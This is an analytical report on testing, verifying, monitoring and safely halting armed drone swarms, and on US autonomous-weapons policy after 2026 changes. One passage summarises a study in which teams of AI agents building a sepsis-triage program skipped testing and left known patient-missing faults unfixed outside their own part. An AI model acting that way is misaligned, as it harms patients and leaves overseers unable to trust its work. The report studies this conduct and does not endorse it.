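A proof applies to a model, and the real machines may differ from it. When Dixon and colleagues modelled robots moving in turn instead of all at once, even two robots could lose each other forever. They rejected this version as unrealistic because real robots check for neighbours several times during each move. That was reasonable for their robots, but this version might be the better model for drones whose messages are delayed by jamming.

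*Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) also points out that many swarm proofs leave out how robots and their surroundings move, though this movement may determine whether unforeseen behaviour emerges. One line of research modelled the robots' control software closely but could prove results only for fewer than four robots. Kouvaros and Lomuscio left out collision avoidance and acknowledge that their method covers only a small fraction of possible swarms.

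Using several methods together can expose some of these gaps. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) combines simple and detailed simulations with formal verification and a separate validation stage. If a proof and a detailed simulation disagree, at least one of the models is wrong.

Learned components are harder to include. No formula describes what a rocket launcher looks like in every light and from every angle, so a model checker has no complete definition to check a target recogniser against. Engineers can instead prove a conditional statement. In the earlier example of a spreading mistake, false reports tend to die out if each of the 8 recipients has less than a 12.5% chance of adopting one. Trials are still needed to test whether a real drone meets that condition, and their results are subject to the limits of sampling.

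A model can also include an enemy with a fixed list of actions, and the model checker will try them in every order. The proof won't cover a kind of decoy that isn't on the list.

### Is verification impossible?

The Lowy Institute article concludes that the collective behaviour of swarms "cannot be validated and verified", so using them might violate international law. This claim has a mathematical basis, since no single procedure can decide every property of every swarm for groups of all sizes. But researchers can still prove particular properties of particular swarms, as Lomuscio and Pirovano did.

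Engineers can also design a swarm so that checking one drone establishes some properties of the whole group. If they prove that no drone can release its weapon outside a set boundary, then no group of them can either, however the drones interact. The proof depends on each drone measuring its own position correctly, and it doesn't rule out a wrongful attack inside the boundary.

The claim is much stronger if it covers everything a swarm might do. None of these methods could verify the complete behaviour of a large swarm that uses learned software against an enemy who adapts. The answer also depends on whether one assesses the swarm or its individual drones, as Daniel Trusilo argues in a piece for the Lieber Institute. A reviewer therefore needs to ask which property was verified, and whether it concerns the group's mission or each attack.

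### Legal reviews and retesting

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. One question in such a review is whether users can direct the weapon at a particular military target. For an autonomous weapon, the answer depends heavily on test results. A lawyer who reads that a swarm completed 300 missions without a failure should find out how many drones flew, over what terrain and with which version of the software.

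The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for realistic testing before use, regression tests after software changes, and further testing of any new operating state. A regression test repeats earlier checks to make sure an update hasn't damaged safety features.

These rules could still miss a change in group behaviour. The radio upgrade in the earlier example let mistakes multiply, but it gave no drone a new operating state, and each drone flying alone would pass the same tests as before. Testers would also have to repeat the group trials whenever the radio, the number of drones, the mix of models or the targeting software changed.

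### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation leads the Pentagon office that independently oversees tests of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. The budget document *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), lists $336.1 million for operational testing in 2026 and a request of $112.4 million for 2027, a cut of two-thirds. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still drafting the 2027 defence spending bill in mid-November, so Congress may choose a different figure. Another Senate committee wants the office to make sure that autonomous weapons work against "adaptive adversaries", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

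The office had already shrunk. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, reports that it had 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because of the staff cuts. GAO found that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports the auditors' warning that weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls".

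Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the staff cuts in May 2025 because he considered some of the office's work redundant and thought it slowed the delivery of weapons. Former senior officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts could speed up delivery but risked the loss of independent oversight (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*). The armed services carry out much of the testing themselves, so a smaller office might not reduce the number of trials, but it leaves fewer independent people to ask whether 300 clean missions were the right ones to run.

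Outsiders can also check less than before. According to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026), the office removed all its public reports from its website, and two members of Congress demanded an explanation in August 2026.

### What testers should record for live monitoring

Testing leaves some failures undiscovered, so a person or software has to watch for them while the weapons operate. A monitor can recognise abnormal behaviour only if testers have recorded how the group normally behaves. For the twelve drones in the valley, testers might record, for example, that the cameras always covered at least 85% of the ground, that no more than three drones stayed near the same spot for over a minute, and that no drone received the same report more than four times.

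Testers would need to record the test conditions alongside each range of normal behaviour, including the number of drones, the terrain, the weather, the amount of jamming and the software version. If a group of twelve drones is reduced to seven, or crosses from farmland into a town, the range may no longer apply.

The record should also list the warning signs of every failure testers have found, such as a drone that follows the others without regaining contact, or several drones that gather in one place while coverage falls elsewhere. For each sign, testers should measure the time between its first appearance and a wrongful attack. If drones usually start to gather 40 seconds before they attack, a monitor that needs a minute to detect the gathering is too slow.

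## What would monitoring have to watch, and how fast must it act?

A *runtime monitor* is software that checks a system's behaviour against set limits while it operates. For an armed swarm, the monitor would have to detect when the group was behaving wrongly, stop its attacks before they did harm, and keep a record for investigators. Some weapons in service already have parts of such a system. But nobody appears to have published a test of a group-level monitor on an armed swarm, so the case for one rests mostly on work with unarmed robots, simulations and calculations.

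| Part of the regime | What it does | Furthest demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Measure what the group is doing | Small unarmed drones outdoors |
| Detection | Turns the measurements into an alarm | Simulated robots, a few real ones and recordings of drone flights |
| Cut-offs on one weapon | Stop a weapon that breaks a simple rule | Weapons in service |
| Group halts and limits | Pause or cap attacks by the whole swarm | Only proposed for weapons, though stock exchanges use similar pauses |
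| Stop authority | Settles who must stop an attack | Crewed air defences, and teams of AI software agents |
| Records | Preserve what happened, including near misses | Warships log their data, and civil aviation collects near misses |

### Signals from the group

A monitor has to measure things that tend to change when a group goes wrong, and compare them with the testers' record of normal behaviour. It can't measure emergence itself, because emergent behaviour "lacks a consistent definition that yields rigorous tests" (*Singular knee identification to support emergence recognition*, 2024). The examples below are illustrative.

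| Signal | Possible failure | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The group's alignment or spread changes | The formation is breaking up | The drones are dodging an interceptor |
| Many drones change task at once | One report has set off a rush | The commander gave a new order |
| Several drones choose one target | The drones have lost track of who is attacking what | The target needs several hits |
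| Attacks come faster than planned | A false identification is spreading | An enemy column has arrived |
| Many identifications trace back to one sighting | The drones are repeating one mistake | The first drone was right and had the best view |
| Conditions differ from those in the tests | The recorded range of normal behaviour no longer applies | The drones can cope with the new conditions |

Any one signal could have a harmless explanation, so a monitor should weigh several together. It also needs data from the whole group. If a commander allows no more than three drones over a village at once, five drones that are each allowed there can break the limit together, yet a check on any one of them finds nothing wrong. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of limit and several others in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware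 Fabric*. Monitors on individual drones missed every breach, while a monitor that combined their reports found all of them as long as no data went missing. It also identified the drones involved, so a supervisor would know where to look.

The monitor can recognise that 32 reports of a rocket launcher come from one sighting only if each report identifies the drone that first saw the object. Software that merges reports and discards their origins would make this check impossible.

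Alignment is easier to measure, using the order parameter from the Vicsek model. In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025), Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues flew ten small drones outdoors and varied how strongly each one matched its neighbours' headings. The drones milled about in a loose cluster when matching was weak and flew together in roughly the same direction when it was strong. Alignment fluctuated most between these two states, so growing fluctuations might be a sign that a formation is about to break up, though the researchers did not test them as an alarm.

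The results also show how easily engineers could set the wrong limits. In simulation, the fluctuations peaked at matching strengths of 0.05 to 0.075, but outdoors the unstable range was 0.1 to 0.2. Doubling the simulated group to twenty drones roughly doubled the matching strength at which fluctuations peaked. When another drone intruded, the swarm turned sharply and spread out, then realigned within seconds. A monitor that halted the group whenever alignment fell would have interrupted this sensible evasion.

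A group can also look normal because its members are working harder to compensate for a problem. Cowen and Williams give the example of an uncrewed boat that increases engine power to hold its position while seaweed fouls its propeller. The boat stays in position until the engine reaches its limit, then fails without warning. They recommend that automation alert the operator when it is compensating. In the valley search, the surviving drones might fly faster after each loss to keep 85% of the ground covered. A monitor that measured speed and battery use as well as coverage could warn the supervisor several losses earlier than one that measured only coverage.

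### Turning signals into an alarm

The simplest detector raises an alarm when a single measurement crosses a line. It ignores earlier measurements, so it tends to miss a small change that persists. The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, adds the evidence up instead. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain how it works. For each new measurement, the test calculates how likely that measurement would be if the group had gone wrong, divides this by how likely it would be if the group were normal, and takes the logarithm. The result is positive when failure is the better explanation and negative when normal behaviour is. The test adds it to a running score S:

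new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + log-likelihood ratio)

It raises an alarm when the score, S, reaches a threshold, h. S never falls below zero, so an hour of normal behaviour can't build up a negative score that would delay detection of a later failure.

Suppose testers found that four or more drones crowded around one spot in 10% of the seconds of a normal mission, but in 50% of seconds once a rush like the one to the farmyard had begun. A crowded second then adds ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1) = 1.61 to the score, and an uncrowded second adds ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) = −0.59. If h is 4 and the monitor records an uncrowded second, a crowded one, an uncrowded one and then two crowded ones, the score goes 0, 1.61, 1.02, 2.63, 4.24, and the alarm sounds in the fifth second.

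During a rush, the score rises an average of 0.51 a second, so the typical delay is about h ÷ 0.51 seconds. If the measurements are independent, the average time between false alarms is at least eʰ seconds.

| Threshold h | Typical delay | Average time between false alarms, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 seconds | 55 seconds |
| 6 | 12 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 10.5 | 21 seconds | 10 hours |

The delay grows in proportion to the threshold, while the guaranteed time between false alarms grows exponentially. Raising the threshold enough to lengthen the delay from 8 seconds to 21 therefore makes false alarms far rarer, but is only an option if the extra 13 seconds are acceptable. A second, independent and equally informative signal would make the score rise twice as fast and cut the delay at the highest threshold to about 10 seconds.

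In practice the measurements would not be independent, because drones that crowd together in one second will probably still be together in the next. The guarantee would therefore fail, and engineers would have to set the threshold from recorded flights.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off with a change too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, the test detected the change after 60 measurements. With a threshold of 1, it would have given a false alarm long before the change happened. The monitor's speed also depends on how often the drones report, since 60 measurements take one second at 60 per second and two months at one per day.

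The basic test requires a description of what failure looks like, which engineers won't have for an emergent failure nobody has seen. *Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that learns the new pattern as the data arrive. In one simulated comparison, with both tests set to give about one false alarm per 5,000 measurements, the test given the pattern in advance took about 20 measurements to detect it and the learning version took 87, about four times as many.

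Lee and colleagues also ran their test on recordings of four outdoor flights by 30 drones. In three flights, the test's strongest response came 7, 8 and 37 seconds before the largest change in the swarm's movement. In the fourth, which included obstacles, it came 409 seconds after the change. The results show that the test responds to real changes in a swarm. They don't show how soon a live alarm would have sounded, because the researchers found the strongest responses by looking back over whole recordings.

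### What detectors have achieved on robots

Most research on swarm monitoring is about finding one faulty robot among healthy ones. In the simplest method, robots regularly signal that they are working. *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* describes a system in which robots flash lights in sync and treat a neighbour as faulty if it stops flashing in sync. This detects a robot that has stopped working entirely, but not one that flashes on time while doing the wrong thing.

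In *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* (2017), Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis tried to detect faulty robots in a simulated swarm of 20. Each robot observed how its neighbours moved, treated common behaviour as normal and rare behaviour as suspicious, and voted on which robots were faulty. When all the robots had the same task, the swarm correctly identified the faulty robot about 89% of the time for five kinds of fault, but only 55% and 32% of the time for two others. The swarm missed some faults because healthy robots moved out of the faulty robot's way.

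The swarm correctly accepted healthy robots 97 to 99% of the time, so with 20 healthy robots, an average of 0.2 to 0.6 were falsely suspected at any moment. Detection took 51 seconds on average, and 127 seconds when the robots' clocks were a few seconds out of step. These robots moved slowly, so a detector for fast drones might need less time, but harm could also occur sooner.

Comparing each robot with the majority has a more serious weakness when monitoring for emergent behaviour, because most of the robots may be misbehaving. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms*, simulated ten robots whose motors and sensors gradually wore out. His detector worked well while up to five were deteriorating. With six or more, false alarms about motors increased, because a healthy robot could now be the unusual one. Similarly, if eleven drones in the earlier example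 circled the farmyard and one kept searching the valley as it should, the comparison would flag the one that was searching.

A monitor can avoid this by comparing the group with a record of normal behaviour from testing. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) describes a partial version of this method. A neural network learns how robots normally move as they spread out over an area, and the detector flags any robot whose movement is unlikely. The researchers tested it in simulation and on real robots. Because the detector checks robots one at a time, it might miss a bad pattern made up of ordinary movements.

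*SwarmReconGuard* (2026) looks for such a pattern in software agents that jointly gather information about a target while each appears harmless. A cumulative-sum test detected 53% of these efforts with 100 agents, 34% with 1,000 and 57% with 10,000. A version that combined several kinds of evidence reached 86% with 10,000 agents but was ineffective with 100 or fewer. More evidence didn't always help, as one detector did better after the researchers removed its information about connections between agents. The results can't be used to predict how well a monitor would work on drones, but they are a reason to doubt any untested assumption of a 95% detection rate.

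### Why the first halt should be automatic

Suppose a group does harm 40 seconds after it starts to go wrong. The monitor takes 12 seconds to detect the problem, messages take 3 seconds, and a person takes 30 seconds to understand the alarm and decide. The attack stops after 45 seconds, which is 5 seconds too late. If the monitor halts the attack without waiting for the person, the attack stops after 15 seconds, and the person can use the next 30 seconds to decide whether to resume it.

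An *automatic halt* is a pause or stop triggered by a crossed limit, without waiting for a person. The obvious objection is that most halts would be mistakes. Suppose that 1 mission in 1,000 goes wrong, and that the monitor raises an alarm in 95% of those missions and in 2% of normal ones. In 100,000 missions, it would produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission goes wrong | 95 | 5 | 100 |
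| Mission goes normally | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| **Total** | **2,093** | **97,907** | **100,000** |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are correct, or about 4.5%. The monitor is fairly accurate, but normal missions are so common that false alarms on a small share of them far outnumber the correct alarms. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. If two monitors made their mistakes independently, requiring both to agree would raise the share of correct alarms to about 69%, although they would catch only 90% of failures. The improvement would be much smaller if both monitors relied on the same faulty data.

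With one monitor, a supervisor would see about 21 false alarms for every real one. Many of the Australian cadets distrusted an AI for the rest of a session after a single mistake, so a supervisor who has dismissed 21 false alarms will probably be slow to believe the next alarm. This is another reason the first halt should not depend on a person.

Halting at every alarm prevents harm 95 times and interrupts a normal mission 1,998 times, so automatic halts are worthwhile if the harm prevented in a bad mission is more than 21 times the harm done by a needless halt. For drones searching for parked launchers, a needless halt might mean 30 seconds of circling, a small loss compared with an attack on a farmyard. If the monitor instead responded by destroying the drones, the army would lose 1,998 healthy swarms. The first response should therefore be reversible, pausing new attacks while the drones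 keep flying.

By the same calculation, halting is sometimes the worse choice. A warship that holds fire for 30 seconds during a missile attack may sink. Commanders could exempt defence against incoming missiles from the halt, but Patriot fired at the Tornado in 2003 because it had classified the jet as a missile. An exemption would be safer if it also depended on something the classifier couldn't get wrong, such as a narrow zone around the ship or a cap on the number of shots.

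### The five-second pause of 2010

The flash crash on American markets shows that a very short automatic pause can interrupt a feedback loop between machines. On 6 May 2010, the price of a heavily traded futures contract on American shares fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes, while automated traders rapidly passed contracts back and forth. According to the American market regulators' joint report, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, because further sales could have pushed the price down too far. The safeguard worked without anyone having to recognise the crash or decide to stop it. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

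A five-second pause might do less for a swarm than it did for the market. The exchange could stop everyone who traded the contract, but an army can pause only its own weapons, and the enemy may use the time to attack. The pause also let buyers return to the market, which dealt with the cause of the fall. A pause over the farmyard would leave the false report in the drones' shared data, so they would resume the rush after five seconds unless someone corrected the report. The exchanges also later cancelled many of the most extreme trades, but nobody can cancel an attack that has killed someone.

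The pause covered only one contract. Many individual shares kept falling after it, and a few briefly sold for a penny. Similarly, if an army paused one group of drones, other units that had received the same false report could still attack the farmyard.

### Limits that work without an alarm

In the illustrative case, the monitor misses 5 of every 100 failures, and fixed limits can cap the harm from those 5. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes limits on a weapon's tasks, target types, operating time and area as forms of human control, alongside interfaces that let people monitor, override or deactivate the weapon.

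Each drone can enforce limits on time and area for itself, but a limit on the number of attacks is harder because it applies to the whole swarm. If each of twelve drones may attack once, the swarm can make twelve wrong attacks before any drone exceeds its own limit. As an illustration, a person could issue the swarm three electronic permits, each good for one attack, and a drone would need to hold one before attacking. A drone passing its permit to a better-placed neighbour would delete its own copy before sending it, so a lost message could waste a permit but couldn't create an extra one. An undetected failure would then cause at most three wrong attacks before a person had to issue more permits.

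A separate *safety controller* could enforce these limits. This is a small program or circuit between the targeting software and the weapon's release mechanism. It blocks the release unless the drone is inside its area, its time has not run out, it holds a permit and nobody has ordered a halt. Engineers can prove far more about a few fixed checks than about a large neural network, and updating the targeting software doesn't change the checks. The controller needs its own clock and position sensor, or one fault could defeat both it and the targeting software. It can't distinguish a launcher from an irrigation pipe inside the area.

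Weapons have used simple cut-offs like this for a long time. In 1944, the American submarine Tang sank after its own torpedo circled back and hit it. Many later torpedoes carry a device that shuts them down if they turn back towards the submarine, whatever their guidance system is doing. A more recent system on American F-16 fighters takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted. It pulls the aircraft up and then returns control to the pilot. Both devices protect one machine against one well-understood danger, which is much easier than recognising a bad pattern in a group of machines.

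### Jamming and deliberate triggers

A *fail-safe state* is what a weapon does by default when it loses contact or crosses a limit. It might hold fire and keep searching, return to base, land or destroy itself. The best choice depends on the setting, since a drone that lands may let the enemy obtain its software, and one that destroys itself over a town may kill the people the fail-safe was meant to protect.

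The weapon must first detect that it has lost contact. Kekatos and colleagues simulated 300 missions with irregular communications. When the monitor treated two seconds of silence as a loss of contact, it gave about 2.9 false warnings per mission. With a five-second limit, it gave about 0.5 and took around 4 seconds to detect jamming. With a ten-second limit, it gave no false warnings but took about 9 seconds to detect jamming. They considered five seconds the best compromise. Each signal also needs a time stamp so that drones don't treat an old, relayed signal as new.

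Jamming can also make a group that is breaking a limit appear to comply. If five drones over a village exceed the limit but two lose their radios, a monitor will count only three, which is within the limit. Kekatos and colleagues compared a monitor that ignored gaps in its data with one that tracked missing reports. When they deleted a report or silenced a drone, the first wrongly gave the all-clear nine times across four kinds of group limit. The second never did, because it returned "unknown" when it lacked the evidence. It took 1.2 milliseconds to check a simulated swarm of 1,000, so communications are likely to be the bottleneck.

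Someone still has to decide in advance what the weapons do when the answer is "unknown". As with a lost link to a supervisor, jamming helps the enemy whether the weapons hold fire or carry on. A compromise is to let drones finish attacks on specific targets a person has already approved, but not start new ones. This gives up some military advantage, and commanders who are losing a battle may reject it.

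An enemy could also trigger halts, for example by placing decoys that make drones crowd together. Without a monitor, the same decoys would draw the swarm into attacking a farmyard, so a pause may be the smaller loss. Repeated triggers are more dangerous, because they could keep a swarm idle for hours or lead its commander to switch the monitor off. An enemy could also forge halt orders. Secret codes would prevent most forgeries, but a unit with outdated codes might then be unable to send a genuine order.

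### Stopping part of a swarm

*Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Multi-Robot Systems*, a survey, cites research showing that having spare robots to take over from failed ones does not protect a swarm from every fault. *Bugs with Features* (2025) notes that one robot's failure can have catastrophic effects on the group's movement.

A drone that hovers because a supervisor has halted it could cause similar trouble. Its neighbours may slow down to stay with it, or treat it as broken. In one test of *SyncSBC* (2026), a method robots use to check whether they are in step with their swarm, researchers stopped one robot while the others spread out. The method increasingly rated the stopped robot as abnormal. That was correct, but on an armed swarm the same check could raise new alarms about every drone a supervisor had stopped.

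The robots in *Bugs with Features* can exclude neighbours they classify as faulty, such as those moving too slowly. Excluding a halted drone would keep the rest of the swarm moving, but wouldn't stop another drone from taking over its attack. A halted drone should therefore broadcast that it has stopped on orders and which target is off limits. A hold-fire command to the whole group is simpler, since the drones keep their formation. Testers should test both kinds of halt, because either could produce behaviour that never appears in an uninterrupted mission.

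### Who has the authority to stop an attack?

An automatic halt gains time, but someone still has to decide whether to resume. On the Gettysburg in 2024, the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to investigate how a safety problem in a group can become nobody's responsibility.

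Researchers compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers all running the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents could not both catch 95% of cases and stay within the budget, so they had to choose. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, and 5 points or less with another two.

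Teams were less likely to test the assembled program, and agents who saw that it missed patients were less likely to fix it if the fault was outside their own part. Telling every programmer that they were responsible for safety didn't close the gap, and neither did requiring them to report concerns to the manager. Giving one programmer responsibility for the whole system's safety, and permission to change anyone's work, helped with most models but not consistently. It helped reliably when the manager also wrote down the safety requirements. In a second task, where agents recommended news articles, the same combination nearly closed a smaller gap for four of the five models.

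These experiments involved one company's models doing office work, not combat, so they are only suggestive about military crews. But the remedy would be easy for an army to try. Before each mission, it could name one person whose main job is to stop wrongful attacks, and give that person written conditions for doing so. This person should not also command the swarm, since the OFFSET commanders were sometimes overloaded for minutes at a time. Other crew members could also be allowed to pause attacks, because a mistaken pause usually does little harm, but only the named person should be able to resume them.

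That person also needs a working command to turn the weapon off. The Lieber Institute's essay on re-entering the loop argues that commanders can't be held responsible for an errant weapon they cannot turn off. Similarly, if a commander can disable the monitor after a run of false alarms, the system should record who did so and when. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell whether the monitor failed or was off.

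### What to record

To reconstruct a group failure, investigators would need more than a recording from each drone's camera. The log should include:

- each drone's position, task and messages, with the origin of every identification;
- the monitor's measurements and score before each alarm;
- what the supervisor's screen displayed, and every order to halt, resume or change a limit;
- the software version on each machine.

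The machines also need a common clock. In Kekatos and colleagues' simulations, once clocks differed by ten seconds, the monitor could no longer determine whether a drone had entered a zone before or after receiving permission, and investigators would have the same difficulty.

Attack drones usually destroy their logs when they explode. They could send short summaries of the logs to the control station or nearby drones during the flight, though this uses radio capacity and may reveal their position. The logs should also be encrypted, since Ukrainian investigators found a list of the objects the Zaporizhzhia drone had learned to attack in its unencrypted computer.

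Armed forces should collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. Near misses would include wrongful attacks that a monitor or a person stopped, and halts that turned out to be unnecessary. One model is the confidential reporting system that NASA has run for American civil aviation since 1976. The regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. A similar rule would give supervisors less reason to hide a mistaken halt or a wrongful attack they almost failed to catch.

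Near-miss reports would show how many alarms were false, but not how many failures the monitor missed. In the illustrative 100,000 missions, only 5 of the 97,907 without an alarm went wrong. If reviewers examined a random 1% of those 97,907, they would find on average 0.05 failures. Trainers would learn more by staging known failures in exercises. By the rule for clean test records, the monitor would have to catch about 60 staged failures in a row before trainers could be 95% confident that it misses no more than 5%. The result would cover only the kinds of failure they had thought to stage.

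## What do military policy and international law now require?

Neither American policy nor the laws of war require a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon, and neither contains rules written for swarms. The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to revise it, and the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation on autonomous weapons, which the Arms Control Association has summarised. The most relevant laws of war are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It also requires legal reviews of new weapons.

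| Does it require... | Directive 3000.09 | NSPM-11 | Senate committee's draft, as summarised | Additional Protocol I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack? | No | No | Not mentioned | No |
| Supervision during operation? | Only as a condition of some exemptions | An ability to monitor | Weapons must allow it | Not explicitly |
| Live monitoring? | Monitoring for changes in conditions and use | An ability to monitor operation and outcomes | Adequate data for the people in control | No |
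| A means to stop? | Procedures to deactivate functions | An ability to take corrective action | Methods to intervene or terminate | A duty to suspend some attacks, but no technical means |
| Records and incident reports? | Data collection, but no duty to report incidents | No | Target-selection records and an incident repository | Commanders must report breaches of the law |
| Special rules for swarms? | No | No | Not mentioned | No |

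### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on factors such as where the weapon operates, what it does, how it might fail and how much time there is to decide.

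Suppose a commander sends twelve drones to search an empty valley for rocket launchers and lets them attack for an hour without further approval. The commander has judged the place, the time and the kind of target, and a reviewer might well find that judgment appropriate. The same order over a town would be much harder to defend. The directive sets no limit on the time or the number of civilians nearby, so careful reviewers could disagree about the cases in between.

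NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require an operator in the loop. The official may have been describing current practice, or using "in the loop" to mean that some person is responsible.

The directive sets some conditions that make judgement possible. Displays must make clear what the operator needs to do and what the machine will do by itself. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in what the weapon can and can't do. These rules address some of the faults behind the Vincennes and Patriot accidents, but a well-trained supervisor with a clear display may still have only ten seconds to stop an attack.

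The directive also requires a weapon to stop or seek further input if it can't finish an engagement within the intended time and area. Each drone in a swarm can meet this requirement while the group does something nobody wanted. For example, twelve drones could all attack the same farmyard within the permitted time and area, because the directive doesn't limit the number of attacks.

It is less clear whether someone must always be able to stop the weapon. One of the department's principles for AI, which the directive applies to AI in weapons, calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Yet the directive also allows autonomous weapons that nobody supervises, and nobody can deactivate a drone by radio once jamming has cut its link. One way to reconcile the two is to have the weapon deactivate itself when it crosses a limit, such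 as a boundary or a deadline, but that wouldn't stop unintended behaviour that the weapon can't detect.

### Senior review and its exemptions

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. They must approve it again before troops use it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The first review covers the design and test plans, and the second covers what tests have shown, including whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

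The officials must also verify that a "monitoring regime" is in place to identify changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could contribute to failures. Such monitoring might reveal that drones tested over farmland were now flying over towns. A programme office could probably comply by reviewing flight data once a month, because the requirement does not call for a runtime monitor that watches a swarm second by second and halts it.

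Four kinds of weapon don't need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their users intend them to act autonomously;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against urgent or saturation attacks, and target only objects;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones or other uncrewed vehicles, and target only objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

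The second exemption suits Phalanx, but it also covers networked weapons some distance from the base they protect. Scharre and Horowitz had found supervised defences tolerable partly because supervisors were close enough to disable them physically. A supervisor who depends on a network can lose control when it fails, which is also when the weapons are most likely to have incomplete information about what is in the air.

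The third exemption could matter more for swarms. A group of armed drones that protects other drones could qualify, and this exemption doesn't require the attack to be urgent or overwhelming. The supervisor must still be able to step in, but the directive doesn't limit how many weapons one person may supervise.

Weapons that qualify for these exemptions must still meet the directive's other requirements. Even a semi-autonomous weapon needs testing, a legal review and a design that allows human judgement. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons at all.

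A weapon that has passed senior review needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. That list does not include the number of weapons working together or the links between them. Officials could therefore conclude that the radio upgrade in the earlier illustration, which let mistakes multiply, needs no new review, unless they decided that it changed the weapon's algorithms or mission.

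The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The U.S. Congress measure *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would make notice of such waivers a requirement of federal law. Notice would let outsiders count how often officials used the waiver, but would not make officials conduct the review.

In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that some of the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, did not closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects surveyed included systems that recognise targets and see through camouflage.

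### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is apparently still the latest public one.

The memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the use of AI, but it also requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "controllable". The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's workings and results, and to correct it when necessary. This rule is broader than the directive because it covers all AI in national security, including software that only recommends targets. It is also vague about timing. If engineers fix a swarm's software the morning after it attacks a farmyard, they have monitored an outcome and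 taken corrective action, even though they did not prevent the attack.

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or materially change AI that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An army has good reason to want this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off its weapons during a battle. But a company that noticed its model behaving dangerously would have to persuade the military to act. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command, not with outside regulators.

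The memorandum's public text defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing and recovering from failures. None of its orders uses the term, so the public text does not require agencies to report incidents. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, which could contain such a requirement.

Researchers disagree about how far the revision should go. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is part of a munition or is software that commands munitions. Under this definition, a program that assigns targets to fifty drones would be an autonomous weapon, even if each drone attacks only the target it receives. A manufacturer might otherwise argue that no drone selects anything and that the program isn't a weapon.

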